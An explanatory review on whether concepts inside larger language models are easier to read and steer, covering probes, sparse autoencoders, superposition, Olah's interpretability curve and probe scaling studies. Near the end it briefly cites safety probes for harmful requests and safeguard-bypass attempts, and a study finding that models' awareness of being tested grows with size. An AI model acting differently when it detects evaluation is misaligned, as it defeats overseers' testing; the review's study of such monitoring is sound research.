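# Does interpretability improve with scale? Concepts and interventions in larger language models

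## What it means for a concept to be clean and an intervention reliable

Interpretability research tries to explain an AI model's behaviour from what happens inside it. A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, predicts text using billions of numerical weights. A training procedure sets those weights, so developers know how a model was trained but not what it learned. Researchers can still find recognisable concepts among a model's internal numbers ("this text is in French", "this statement is true") and can sometimes change the output by changing those numbers. They developed many of their methods on small models, but the models in wide use have become much larger. It therefore matters whether concepts become easier to read, better separated and easier to change as models grow, or the reverse.

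### Activations, layers and directions

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention block, which brings in information from other tokens, and a feed-forward block (MLP), which processes each token's vector separately. Both blocks compute an update and add it to the vector. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the step for layer ℓ, with normalisation left aside, as

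h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + Attention_ℓ(h_(ℓ−1)) + MLP_ℓ(h′_ℓ),

where h′_ℓ is the vector after the attention update. The residual stream is this running sum. After the last layer a fixed matrix converts it into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the scores into probabilities for the next token. Activations are the numbers that the model computes for a particular text, in the residual stream or in any other component. They differ from text to text, whereas the weights stay fixed once training ends. The residual-stream vector usually has several thousand entries, according to *J-Space* (2026), an explainer for general readers.

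Suppose a model's activations have three entries, and it represents French along the direction (0.6, 0.8, 0), German along (0.8, −0.6, 0) and formal tone along (0, 0, 1). These directions have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. If a formal letter in French has strength 2 for French and 1 for formal tone, its activation is 2 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) + 1 × (0, 0, 1) = (1.2, 1.6, 1). Multiplying the activation and the French direction entry by entry and adding the products gives the strength of French: 0.72 + 1.28 + 0 = 2. The same operation for German gives 0.96 − 0.96 + 0 = 0, which is correct because the letter contains no German.

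No single entry of the vector stands for French here, because the first entry rises for both French and German. Researchers call a unit that responds to several unrelated concepts polysemantic. The mixing does no harm in this case. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that rotating the axes alone can make every unit respond to two concepts, while the concept directions stay perpendicular and no information is lost.

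The linear representation hypothesis is the assumption that concepts correspond to directions. Barez and colleagues treat it as a useful approximation that holds only in some settings, because some known representations are curved or spread over several interacting subspaces. They also warn that a direction that works for a concept such as refusal may be only one of several places where the model represents that concept.

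Superposition begins when concepts outnumber dimensions. If a fourth concept, legal text, is added to the invented model at (0, 0.6, 0.8), the French letter has a reading of 0.96 + 0.8 = 1.76 along the legal direction, even though it has no legal content. Such false readings are called interference, and they arise here because a fourth direction in three dimensions cannot be perpendicular to all three others. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) explains why a network may tolerate interference. Most concepts are absent from most texts, so they rarely interfere with each other, and a nonlinear step can filter out small false signals. The number of almost perpendicular directions also grows exponentially with the dimension, so high-dimensional spaces can fit far more concepts with little overlap.

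Shi and colleagues give an example of superposition in which three concepts are represented by directions 120° apart in a plane. If only one concept is present, with strength t, its own reading is t and the other two are −t/2. Setting negative readings to zero then recovers all three values exactly. If all three concepts are present with equal strength, the vectors cancel to zero, and no method can distinguish that text from one with none of them. Superposition is still a hypothesized explanation for the polysemantic units of real language models.

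### Tools for reading and for intervening

A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, that a researcher trains to read one concept from a model's activations. In *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) describe how to probe for sentiment. The researcher collects activations from positive and negative sentences, fits a boundary between the two groups and measures accuracy on new sentences. The direction perpendicular to the boundary can then serve as the concept direction.

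Probes require a concept that somebody has named beforehand. A sparse autoencoder does not. It is a separate small network that rewrites each activation z as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary of directions, which it learns from unlabelled text. Training minimises

‖z − ẑ‖² + λ‖f‖₁,

where ẑ is the rebuilt activation and f lists the strengths of the dictionary entries. The first term penalises errors of reconstruction, the second the use of many entries at once. People or other language models attach a meaning to each entry afterwards, mostly by looking at the texts that activate it.

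A circuit is the subset of a model's components, with the connections between them, that carries out a given task. Researchers usually find circuits by activation patching. For example, a researcher runs the model on "Paris is in" and stores one component's output, then runs it on "Rome is in" and replaces that component's output with the stored one. If the prediction changes from Italy to France, the component carries information that the answer depends on.

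Steering adds a concept direction v to the activations with a chosen strength s, so that h becomes h + s·v. A negative s pushes away from the concept. A concept swap replaces the representation of one concept by that of another. In the version that *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes, one expresses the activation in coordinates along the two directions, exchanges the coordinates and leaves everything perpendicular to both directions alone:

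h_new = h + V(σ(c) − c).

The columns of V are the two directions, c holds the coordinates and σ exchanges them. Steering the French letter towards German with strength 2 gives (2.8, 0.4, 1), which reads as French 2 and German 2. Swapping French for German instead gives (1.6, −1.2, 1), which reads as French 0 and German 2, with formality still 1.

Researchers usually apply these tools to models that were not trained to be understandable, an approach called post-hoc interpretability. Built-in interpretability means training a model so that specified internal parts can be understood, for example by forcing most of its weights to zero or by routing its computation through a layer of predefined human concepts.

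### Five properties that can come apart

"Easier to understand" covers at least five measurable things, and a model may gain on one while it loses on another.

Readability is how accurately a simple readout decodes a concept from the activations. It is usually measured by the accuracy of a linear probe on new examples, which means little without a baseline. If nine in ten texts are not in French, a probe that always answers "not French" is right 90% of the time. The result also depends on the type of readout. Shi and colleagues consider two concepts that share a single number. One concept raises the number by 1, the other lowers it by 1, and each is present independently with probability p. The best linear readout accounts for half of the variance of each concept, whatever the value of p. A readout that treats positive and negative values separately accounts for 1 − p/(1 − p) of the variance,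 or about 99% when p is 1%. A linear probe can therefore score poorly even when the activations encode the concept.

Separation is the absence of entanglement, that is, of overlap between one concept's representation and another's. A reading along a direction v contains the wanted concept i plus a contribution from every other concept j:

v·h = (v·w_i) f_i + Σ (v·w_j) f_j,

where w is a concept's direction and f its strength. Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater (2026), in *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models*, turn the idea into four measurements on a concept subspace, meaning the direction or few directions assigned to the concept. Take gender and profession in short biographies. Retention is how accurately a classifier predicts gender from the gender subspace, and so belongs with readability. Leakage is how accurately it still predicts gender from everything outside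 that subspace. Purity is the error rate for profession inside the gender subspace, where a high value is good. Interference is the error rate for profession after the removal of the gender subspace, where a low value is good. Full separation may be out of reach for reasons that have nothing to do with the model, since some pairs of concepts are entangled in themselves.

The length of an explanation is the number of parts it needs. For a sparse autoencoder, this can be the number of dictionary entries active on an average token, and for a circuit, the number of components or connections. The count is informative only alongside a measure of fidelity. Ferrando and colleagues pair it with the loss recovered, which reflects how much of the model's predictive performance remains when the reconstructed activations replace the originals. An explanation with twenty entries that preserves 70% of the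 performance can't be compared on length alone with one that uses forty and preserves 95%, because the shorter one leaves more of the performance unexplained.

Response to steering covers both the success rate, which is the share of attempts that produce the intended change, and side effects, such as garbled text or a shift in some other behaviour. Both depend on the steering strength s. If 60 of 100 steered answers mention the target concept but 30 of those 60 are gibberish, a success rate of 60% overstates how well the method works. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) guard against this in *Decodability is Not Causality* with a "coherence gate". On a true-or-false task, they interpret changed answers only when the model still responds with "True" or "False".

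Response to a concept swap is a stricter test because the experimenter specifies the correct new answer in advance. For example, a researcher might ask a model for the currency of the country whose capital is Tokyo, and swap Japan for Mexico in the middle layers. Almost any damage could stop the model from answering "yen", but it will answer "peso" only if the later layers use the new concept. Here too, reports should state whether the success rate covers all attempted swaps or only those on questions that the model answered correctly beforehand.

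A concept can be perfectly readable and still be entangled with another. In a model with two-dimensional activations, for example, French might have the direction (1, 0) and strength 0 or 2, while formal tone has the direction (0.6, 0.8) and strength 0 or 1. The reading along the French direction is then 0 or 0.6 for texts in other languages and 2 or 2.6 for French texts, so a threshold of 1.3 classifies every text correctly. But steering an informal English text towards French by adding (2, 0) also raises the reading along the formal direction by 2 × 0.6 = 1.2, more than the 1 that a formal tone itself contributes. If the later layers read formality along that direction, the output becomes formal as well as French.

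Suppose an early layer also sets a third number to 1 for French text and to 0 otherwise, and every later layer multiplies that number by zero. A probe can then read the concept from the number without error, but changing the number has no effect on the output. For this reason, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) recommends using probes only to generate hypotheses, which interventions must then confirm. It can also be unclear what a probe has detected. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) gives the example of a probe for grammatical category whose high score may come from the identity of the words. Conversely, a representation can influence the output even when a probe recovers little from it. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) makes this point about image models.

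Shi and colleagues sort such distinctions into six claims about a concept, in rough order of how much each explains: (1) the activations contain some information about it; (2) a specified kind of readout recovers it accurately; (3) a method has identified its actual direction; (4) a reconstruction can replace the activations without changing behaviour; (5) intervening on it changes behaviour along the claimed pathway; and (6) the account predicts new cases it was not fitted to. High readability supports the second claim. Steering and swaps bear on the fifth, but success there may not establish the sixth.

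### What "larger" can mean

Scale is the size of a training run, commonly measured in parameters, training tokens or compute. Parameters are the model's adjustable weights. Training tokens are the amount of text the model processed during training. Compute is the number of arithmetic operations. A common rule of thumb is six operations per parameter per token, so a model with 1 billion parameters and 20 billion training tokens needs about 1.2 × 10²⁰. The three measures don't always increase together, since a developer can train a small model on a lot of text. The parameter count can also be ambiguous, because a mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its weights on each token, so its total count exceeds its active count.

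Capability is what a model can do, for instance the share of exam questions it answers correctly. It depends on the quality of the data and the training method as well as on size, so a recent small model can outperform an older large one. If swaps succeed more often in the larger of two models, its concept directions may be cleaner, or it may simply be able to name more currencies.

The cleanest comparison is therefore between models in the same family, which one developer trained at different sizes by nearly the same recipe. For example, probes might reach 80% and 81% accuracy in family A, at 1 and 8 billion parameters, and 90% and 91% in family B, at 30 and 70 billion. Accuracy would then rise eleven points across all four models but only one point within each family, and the gap between the families may come from different training data. Comparisons within a family are still imperfect,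 because larger members usually have both more layers and longer vectors, and developers sometimes train the smallest members to imitate a larger one.

### The basic form of a scaling law

A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts a measured quantity from parameters, tokens or compute. The best-known ones concern the loss, a number that is low when the model gives high probability to the token that actually comes next. In its simplest form,

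loss = floor + A / size^α.

The floor is the loss that would remain at unlimited size, A is how far above the floor the loss of a model of size 1 lies, and the exponent α sets how fast that excess shrinks as size grows. For example, with a floor of 2.0, A = 0.8, α = 0.3 and size in billions of parameters, the formula gives a loss of 2.8 at 1 billion, about 2.4 at 10 billion and about 2.2 at 100 billion. Each tenfold increase in size halves the distance to the floor, because 10^0.3 is almost exactly 2, so each increase reduces the loss by about half as much as the one before. On logarithmic axes, the loss minus the floor is a straight line with slope −α.

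The formula could also be applied to measures other than loss, such as the share of failed concept swaps or the error rate of a probe. There are arguments for these measures either rising or falling with scale. A curve fitted to a handful of models is a basis for extrapolation only after it has correctly predicted results for models that weren't used to fit it.

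## Why larger models might be easier or harder to understand

Arguments about how model size affects interpretability predate most of the measurements. Three of them give reasons why larger models might be easier to understand, and one gives reasons why they might be harder. Each argument depends on premises that can be false independently of one another.

### Olah's curve and the "valley of confused abstractions"

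Chris Olah, who led an interpretability team at OpenAI at the time, used to sketch interpretability as a curve against model strength. Evan Hubinger published the sketch in 2019 in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, a forum post that gives Hubinger's own account of Olah's opinions. The curve starts high because the coefficients of a simple model, such as a linear regression, are easy to read. It falls for somewhat larger models, which lack the capacity to express the concepts they need and rely on confused ones that only partly match the real thing. This dip became known as the "valley of confused abstractions". With more capacity, the curve rises as models learn "crisp abstractions", then falls again around human-level performance as their concepts, though still crisp, become alien to people.

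The curve's hopeful prediction, that models become easier to understand as they become more capable, depends on three premises: confused concepts come from a lack of capacity, more capable models have crisper concepts, and researchers can find crisp concepts more easily.

Olah's evidence for crisper concepts came from image classifiers, and he described it in a comment on a later forum post, *Is the “Valley of Confused Abstractions” real?*. A model that recognises handwritten digits is easy to understand if it has no hidden layer, but very hard with one hidden layer. Large convolutional networks for digits or small photographs are perhaps slightly easier. AlexNet, which classifies larger photographs, is noticeably more interpretable, and its successor InceptionV1 is more interpretable still. Olah called these observations qualitative and unsystematic. He wrote that he had made the curve as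 a vague intuition for a talk in about 2017, and that people shouldn't take it too seriously.

The observations also don't isolate the effect of size, because the dataset changes between models and InceptionV1 has roughly a tenth of AlexNet's parameters. At most, the comparison supports a link between interpretability and capability. Zimmermann and colleagues later compared vision models systematically and found that scale alone did not improve interpretability (see the section on the size of explanations).

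Olah listed several possible causes other than a lack of capacity. One is overfitting. A model that memorises special cases may have features that make little sense to a reader, and the larger photograph dataset leaves less opportunity for memorisation. If so, the amount of data matters as well as the parameter count, and a larger model trained on the same text could become harder to understand. Another possibility is that the later vision models happened to have less superposition. The two could also combine, since a feature that detects one memorised case is almost never active, and rare features are the easiest to store in overlapping directions. Finally, the pattern might be peculiar to vision, or to the models he studied. He suspected a mixture, but thought superposition was the main cause in language models, whose features seem much rarer than those of vision models.

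Neel Nanda, another interpretability researcher, doubted that language models have a valley. In an exchange reproduced in the forum post, he pointed out that one-layer transformer language models are easier to interpret than large ones, whereas tiny image models are very hard to interpret. The post's author replied that one-layer transformers might sit on the high left end of the curve, with current large models still in the valley. That is possible, but it makes the curve a weaker prediction, because a decline in interpretability at any size would fit it unless somebody can say beforehand where the valley lies. One commenter suggested that the two kinds of model differ because text arrives in discrete tokens, which suit clean algorithms, while an image model must use many parameters to turn pixels into usable features.

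In a review of Hubinger's post, Daniel Filan argued that researchers won't necessarily be able to find a model's concepts just because they are crisp. People easily understand each other's concepts, but neuroscientists struggle to recover those concepts from the brain's wiring and chemistry. Filan also doubted that the evidence from vision models showed human-like concepts. A wide enough search for the image that most strongly activates a neuron often turns up something bizarre, which suggests that researchers don't know what the neuron represents.

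### The argument from room

Larger models may be easier to understand because they usually have longer activation vectors. In a space with more dimensions, the directions that represent different concepts can overlap less.

Take two directions u and v of length 1, chosen at random in d dimensions. Only the angle between them matters, so we can rotate the axes until v = (1, 0, …, 0). Their overlap u·v is then u₁, the first entry of u. Because u has length 1,

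u₁² + u₂² + … + u_d² = 1.

Since u points in a random direction, all d terms have the same expected value, which must be 1/d. Therefore

E[(u·v)²] = 1/d,

and the typical overlap is the square root of this, 1/√d. It comes to about 0.044 for d = 512 and 0.011 for d = 8,192. Vectors sixteen times as long give a quarter of the overlap.

The error in a reading comes from the combined interference of all the other concepts in the text. Suppose k of them are active, each with strength 1 and a random direction. Each adds a small positive or negative error. The expected squares of these errors add up to k/d, so the typical total error is √(k/d). If all the errors happen to have the same sign, the total is about k/√d. The table compares the two widths for a small model with 20 active concepts, where the reading of a concept that is present should be 1.

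| Active concepts (d = 512 → d = 8,192) | Typical error | Error if all overlaps have the same sign |
|---|---|---|
| 20 → 20 (constant) | 0.20 → 0.05 | 0.88 → 0.22 |
| 20 → 80 (grows as √d) | 0.20 → 0.10 | 0.88 → 0.88 |
| 20 → 320 (grows as d) | 0.20 → 0.20 | 0.88 → 3.54 |

The argument requires the number of active concepts to grow more slowly than the width d, because the typical error doesn't fall if the two grow in proportion. A larger model may have more active concepts for the same text because it may represent more of the content, such as an allusion or the writer's likely age. The total number of concepts the model can represent matters much less, since inactive concepts cause no interference.

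The last column resembles a theoretical bound that Shi and colleagues review. For one fixed linear readout to stay accurate for every combination of k active concepts, the width must grow almost as k², but only logarithmically with the number of stored concepts. A readout that searches for the smallest set of concepts that could explain the activation needs a width only roughly proportional to k, if the directions are suitable. A linear probe might therefore gain less from width than a more complex decoder, at least in the worst case.

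It might seem that training could do far better than random directions. On average it can't do much better once concepts greatly outnumber dimensions. For N directions of length 1, a lower bound in the same survey implies a mean squared overlap of at least

(N − d) / (d(N − 1)).

With ten times as many concepts as dimensions, the average squared overlap between concept directions is at least about 0.9/d, where d is the number of dimensions, against 1/d for random directions. Training can, however, affect which concepts overlap. Two concepts that rarely occur together can share a direction without raising the loss much. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025), which uses such overlaps to explain why loss falls with model size, also finds a typical overlap of 1/√d, but the most important features are nearly perpendicular and the less important ones overlap more.

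Concepts can also overlap for reasons other than crowding. "French" and "mentions Paris" often occur together, and a model may give them similar directions because the similarity is useful. In the toy models that Shi and colleagues describe, correlated concepts form clusters and rings that resemble structures found in language models. Extra width gives no reason to expect these overlaps to shrink. Training also doesn't always use the available width. The survey cites work by Lecomte and colleagues on networks that had enough dimensions for every feature, but where some neurons still responded to several features. Random starting weights had placed those features on the same neuron, and the training penalty or noise could keep them there.

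### The argument from convergence

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that neural networks with different training data and objectives are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. If larger models do converge, their concepts might also be closer to the ones people use. The paper gives three reasons to expect convergence, each with a weak point.

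Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, so training a model on more tasks narrows the range of representations it can use. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that this holds only for systems that must do many things well. A narrow system may do better with shortcuts. Some of the similarity between current models may also come from researchers who favour human-like systems and from the hardware available to them.

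A model with greater capacity is more likely to be able to reach the best representation, if one exists. But models can't reach the same representation from different information. For example, the sentence "I believe in the freedom of speech" is hard to convey in a picture.

Lastly, networks tend towards simple solutions, and Huh and colleagues hypothesize that this tendency grows with size. But interpretability also depends on the person studying the network, who may not find its solutions simple.

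Huh and colleagues' main evidence is a comparison of language models with vision models on 1,024 Wikipedia images and their captions. For each image, they listed the ten most similar images according to the vision model and the ten captions most similar to its own according to the language model. The score is the average share of the ten that appear in both lists, matching each image to its caption. Better language models scored higher, but the best score was only 0.16 out of 1, and they left open whether the remaining gap was noise or real disagreement.

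Part of such a trend can come from size alone. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that some similarity measures give wide models a positive score even when their activations are unrelated. Centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares the overall pattern of similarities across all the inputs, has a chance level that grows as d/n, where n is the number of inputs. In the comparison above, d/n ranged from 0.19 to 8. The nearest-neighbour score has a chance level of k/(n − 1), where k here is the number of neighbours, which gives 10/1,023, or about 0.01, at any width. Researchers also often report the best match among all pairs of layers. Deeper models have more pairs, so their best match rises by chance.

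Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by shuffling the captions so that they no longer belonged to their images. They recalculated the score after each shuffle, including the search for the best pair of layers, and took the value τ that only about 5% of shuffled scores exceed. The corrected score is

(s − τ) / (1 − τ),

or zero if s is below τ. A raw score of 0.5 with τ = 0.4 becomes 0.17, for example. Across 204 pairs of vision and language models, the correlation between linear CKA and the language model's capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after the correction. For the nearest-neighbour score it stayed near 0.85. Width and depth therefore account for much of the apparent convergence in overall geometry, but not for the growing agreement about which items are neighbours.

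That agreement may be quite coarse. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, note that ten neighbours out of 1,024 are about 1% of the collection, so a match may mean only that both models group cars with cars. When they searched 15 million items, the ten-neighbour score for one language model and one vision model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of language models, or of vision models, kept scores between 0.35 and 0.62 in collections of similar size. Agreement between text and images stayed stable when the neighbourhood grew with the collection so that it was always 1% of the items. Koepke and colleagues also tested 55 language models in the original setting. The upward trend didn't continue in recent models when capability was measured by reasoning and knowledge tests, but it partly continued for two measures close to next-word prediction.

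The disagreement between text and images matters less here than for the hypothesis itself, because this question concerns only language models. Koepke and colleagues compared six language models, which agreed closely even on fine distinctions within a category, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98. But high agreement is weak evidence that the concepts are clean. Nearest neighbours depend only on the similarities between activations, which a rotation leaves unchanged. If two models share the entangled directions for French and formal tone from the previous section, they agree perfectly, but steering either model towards French also changes the formality of its output.

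*A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (2026) treats convergence on a shared representation and the sparsity of that representation as separate hypotheses. An argument for interpretability needs both hypotheses to hold, and a reason to expect the sparse parts to match human concepts. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) adds a philosophical objection, the disjunction problem. If an internal state occurs both with horses and with cows seen in bad light, correlations alone can't show whether it represents "horse" or "horse or badly lit cow", so two models could score as similar even if their states mean different things.

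### More, rarer and less human concepts

Larger models might instead be harder to understand because they use their extra capacity to represent more concepts. Smaller models already represent the common ones, so the added ones are mostly rare. Rare concepts are harder to find and more likely to share directions, and some may have no human name.

Elhage and colleagues give an example of how rare concepts can be. Language models contain information about people with modest public profiles, including several of the paper's authors, who presumably appear in far fewer than one in a million tokens. Even at one in a million, a sample of 10 million tokens contains about ten occurrences, very few for training a probe or learning a dictionary entry. In the paper's toy models, the network packs more concepts into each neuron when the concepts are rarer.

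A model can represent more rare concepts without representing common ones less clearly. Shi and colleagues describe a toy model, due to Scherlis and colleagues, in which the most important concepts each get their own dimension, a middle group shares dimensions, and the network drops the rest. If such a model becomes wider, some concepts in the middle group should get their own dimensions, and some dropped concepts should join the shared group. The representation of "French" could then become cleaner even as the number of entangled concepts grows. Whether interpretability improves on average would depend on which concepts a researcher tests.

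The answer can also depend on how one measures overlap. Elhage and colleagues use "feature dimensionality" for the fraction of a dimension that belongs to a concept. Across all concepts, these fractions add up to at most the number of dimensions, so with 5,120 concepts in 512 dimensions, the average is at most 0.1. With 819,200 concepts in 8,192 dimensions, it is at most 0.01. Two random directions overlap only a quarter as much in the larger space, but each concept overlaps slightly with many more others.

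This could affect steering. Adding a direction with strength s changes the reading of each unrelated concept by about s/√d. Across N concepts, the squared changes add up to about s²N/d, which is 10s² in the small model and 100s² in the large one. Each individual change is smaller in the large model, so the larger total does no harm if later layers ignore small readings. If later layers respond to the combined effect, steering the large model has more side effects.

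The final descent of Olah's curve reflects the claim that concepts become less human. He speculated that AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go by playing against itself, must have abstractions that human players lack. He hoped people could still understand them with effort, and expected the descent to consist of concepts that are very useful once learned but take more and more work to learn. He had already had a mild version of this experience, having learned a lot about telling dog breeds apart from studying image classifiers, so unfamiliar concepts can be understandable. Hubinger thought the final descent might disappear if the person inspecting the model had help from other AI systems.

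It is also unclear where the descent should begin for a language model, because "human level" isn't a single point. The post on the valley points out that GPT-3 was already superhuman in some respects. Training on human writing gives some reason to expect models to learn human concepts. But one commenter argued that predicting internet text is such an odd way to learn about the world that language models might never leave the valley.

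Another commenter there proposed measuring the amount of a model's ability that researchers understand, instead of the share. If they understand nine of a small model's ten abilities and 100 of a large model's 1,000, the share falls from 90% to 10% while the amount grows elevenfold. Neither number may matter much to somebody who wants to monitor one particular concept, but somebody who wants to rule out any hidden harmful behaviour has to worry about the 900 abilities that nobody understands.

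### Predictions for the five properties

Nobody stated these arguments in terms of all five properties, so much of the following table is inference. The column for Olah's curve applies to models still below human level.

| Property | Olah's curve | More room | Convergence | More and rarer concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readability | Falls, then rises | Rises if active concepts grow more slowly than width | May rise for broad categories | Stable for common concepts, poor for the new ones |
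| Separation | Falls, then rises | Rises for unrelated concepts | No clear prediction | Falls for rare concepts |
| Length of explanation | Shorter once proper concepts replace mixed heuristics | No clear prediction | Shorter if larger models find simpler solutions | Longer |
| Response to steering | More reliable beyond the valley | Smaller side effect on each unrelated concept | No clear prediction | More concepts disturbed at once |
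| Response to a concept swap | More reliable beyond the valley | Less disturbance of unrelated concepts | No clear prediction | Less reliable if other concepts also lead to the answer |

Higher probe accuracy in larger models would fit both Olah's curve and the argument from room, so it wouldn't distinguish between them. Measuring the overlap between pairs of concepts would be more informative. If overlap falls with width for unrelated pairs such as "French" and "legal text", but stays the same for related pairs such as "French" and "mentions Paris", the likely cause is the extra room. If it falls for both kinds of pair, the concepts themselves may be getting crisper. Testing common and rare concepts separately would show whether an improvement extends beyond the concepts that smaller models already had. Testing Olah's overfitting explanation would require models with the same number of parameters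 trained on different amounts of text.

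## Whether larger models make concepts easier to read out

Simple probes usually read concepts more accurately from larger models than from smaller ones in the same family, but the gain varies between concepts, and some studies find none. Accuracy may improve because the larger model represents the concept more clearly, but also because it has learned more facts or because its longer activation vectors give the probe more parameters to fit.

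### The first comparisons across model sizes

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, asked whether Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters represent the truth of a statement along a direction in their activations. They wrote simple true and false statements from templates such as "The city of [city] is in [country]", with other templates for translating Spanish words and comparing numbers. They also negated some statements and joined others with "and" or "or". Their probes read the residual stream at the punctuation mark that ends the statement.

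Probes trained on one or two kinds of statement and tested on the others transferred better in the two larger models, 13B and 70B. In both, probes trained only on comparisons of numbers classified more than 95% of the Spanish translations correctly with each of three training methods.

Plots of the activations suggest why. In the 7B model, comparisons of numbers clustered by surface features, such as whether they contained the word "eighty". In the 13B model, true statements separated from false ones, but "larger than" and "smaller than" statements separated in opposite directions, so a direction that fits one set gives the wrong answer on the other. In the 70B model, both sets separated in the same direction. Marks and Tegmark suggest that models of intermediate size may represent something narrower than truth, such as a close association between two words. "Beijing" and "China" are closely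 associated both in "Beijing is in China", which is true, and in "Beijing is not in China", which is false.

True statements are often probable text, so a probe might detect probability instead of truth. To test this, Marks and Tegmark trained probes to separate probable from improbable text. These probes did worse than chance on some of the true-or-false datasets, especially those where false statements are more probable than true ones. For example, after "The city of Paris is not in", the 70B model rates "France" as the most likely country.

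Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, probed for quantities instead of yes-or-no concepts. They ran names of places, people and works through the Llama 2 models and trained linear probes to predict latitude and longitude, or a date, from the activation at the last token of each name. R² is the share of the variation that the probe explains on names it has not seen. It is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a probe that always predicts the average. The last column of the table gives the error for probes trained without a whole country, state, borough, century, decade or year and tested only on names from that block. This error is the share of names that the probe places closer to the correct point than it places the name being tested, and random predictions give 0.5.

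| Dataset | R², 7B | R², 13B | R², 70B | Error on omitted blocks, 7B → 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places in the world | 0.881 | 0.896 | 0.911 | 0.170 → 0.164 |
| Places in the US | 0.799 | 0.825 | 0.864 | 0.192 → 0.188 |
| Places in New York City | 0.219 | 0.237 | 0.359 | 0.473 → 0.433 |
| Deaths of historical figures | 0.785 | 0.804 | 0.835 | 0.133 → 0.119 |
| Songs, films and books | 0.788 | 0.806 | 0.885 | 0.158 → 0.122 |
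| News headlines | 0.564 | 0.645 | 0.746 | 0.264 → 0.200 |

R² rises with model size on every dataset, but the improvement doesn't always extend to regions left out of the probe's training data. For US places, the error fell from 0.144 to 0.121 when that data included other places in the same state, but only from 0.192 to 0.188 when it didn't. Probes tended to put an omitted country or state in the right position relative to others but at the wrong coordinates. Gurnee and Tegmark take this as weak evidence that the models encode geography, while the probes memorise the conversion into latitude and longitude.

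Gurnee and Tegmark found a similar rise with size in Pythia, a family of open models, between 160 million and 6.9 billion parameters. All the Llama models scored well above the Pythia models. They suspect that the amount of training text explains the gap, since Llama 2 was trained on 2 trillion tokens and Pythia on 300 billion.

In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) asked how many neurons a probe needs to detect a feature. They studied seven Pythia models, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and more than 100 features, including programming languages, parts of speech and the occupations of well-known people. Each probe could use at most k neurons from one feed-forward layer, with k ranging from 1 to 256. They scored each probe by F1, which is high only if the probe finds most instances of the feature and raises few false alarms. A feature is sparsely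 represented if F1 stays high when k is small.

On average, representations became sparser as models grew, but the trend varied by feature. Representations of programming languages and facts about people became sparser, while those of parts of speech and compound words hardly changed. The smallest models had the sparsest representations of some of the simplest text features. Gurnee and colleagues suggest two processes with opposite effects on sparsity. Larger models learn rarer features and can give some of them their own neurons. They can also split a broad feature into narrower ones. A small model might have one neuron for words in capitals, while a large model has separate neurons for abbreviations, programming constants and shouting. A probe for "capitals" then needs several neurons in the larger model, even though that model represents capitals in more detail.

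The same study shows that a score can depend heavily on the test data. Gurnee and colleagues found single neurons that almost perfectly distinguished compound words such as "prime factors" from similar phrases. But on a much broader collection of text, those neurons also responded to a huge variety of unrelated phrases.

### Probe studies of 2025 and 2026

Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, compared probes across 20 models from five families on six tasks, including detecting false statements, harmful requests and attempts to bypass a model's safeguards. The examples came in pairs that differed only in the words that decide the label, such as "Bruce Darnell served in United States Army" and the same sentence with "United States Marine Corps". Their main probe reads every layer at every token. They measured performance by AUROC, which for false statements is the probability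 that the probe scores a randomly chosen false statement higher than a randomly chosen true one. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, so they defined error as 1 − AUROC.

With a million labelled examples, the error on the truth task fell from 0.18 in the smallest Qwen2.5 model (0.5 billion parameters) to 0.056 in the largest (72 billion). The fitted curve is

E(N) = 0.15 × N^(−0.22),

where N is the number of parameters in billions. Each doubling of N therefore reduces the error by about 14%. The other four families also improved, at different rates: a doubling reduced the error by 24% in Qwen3.5 but by only 7% in Ministral-3. The error also fell with size on the other five tasks, and a simpler linear probe that reads one layer at the last token gave curves of the same form. Fitted to the smaller models of a family, the curves predicted the next larger model's error to within 0.02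 in 72% of cases.

Larger models also needed fewer labels. Wu and Wei describe the error with D labels as

E(N, D) = E(N) + (0.5 − E(N)) × 3,400 / (3,400 + D√N).

With a million labels, the formula gives an error of about 0.10 at 7 billion parameters and 0.06 at 72 billion. With 1,000 labels, it gives about 0.32 and 0.18, a gap more than three times as large. Researchers who use few labels may therefore conclude that the smaller model represents a concept poorly when the probe only needs more labels.

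Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, trained truth probes on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on the negated versions. They counted any AUROC above 0.5 as success, which is a low bar. The probes failed on all six topics in Llama 2 7B and succeeded on four in Llama 2 13B. In the newer Llama 3.1 family, they succeeded on four topics at 8B, five at 70B, and all six in the 70B version trained to follow instructions. The success rate rises with size within each family, but Llama 3.1 8B does as well as the larger Llama 2 13B, so the training recipe matters too.

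Other studies find similar increases. *Training-free Truthfulness Detection via Sparse MLP Value Vectors* (2025) presents a method that reads truthfulness from vectors inside the feed-forward blocks without training a probe. The method's accuracy rose from 70.3% to 78.4% between the 2B and 9B versions of Google's Gemma 2, and from 66.0% to 70.2% between Llama 2 7B and 13B. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) reports that probes that detect whether a model is being tested improve with model size, following a power law.

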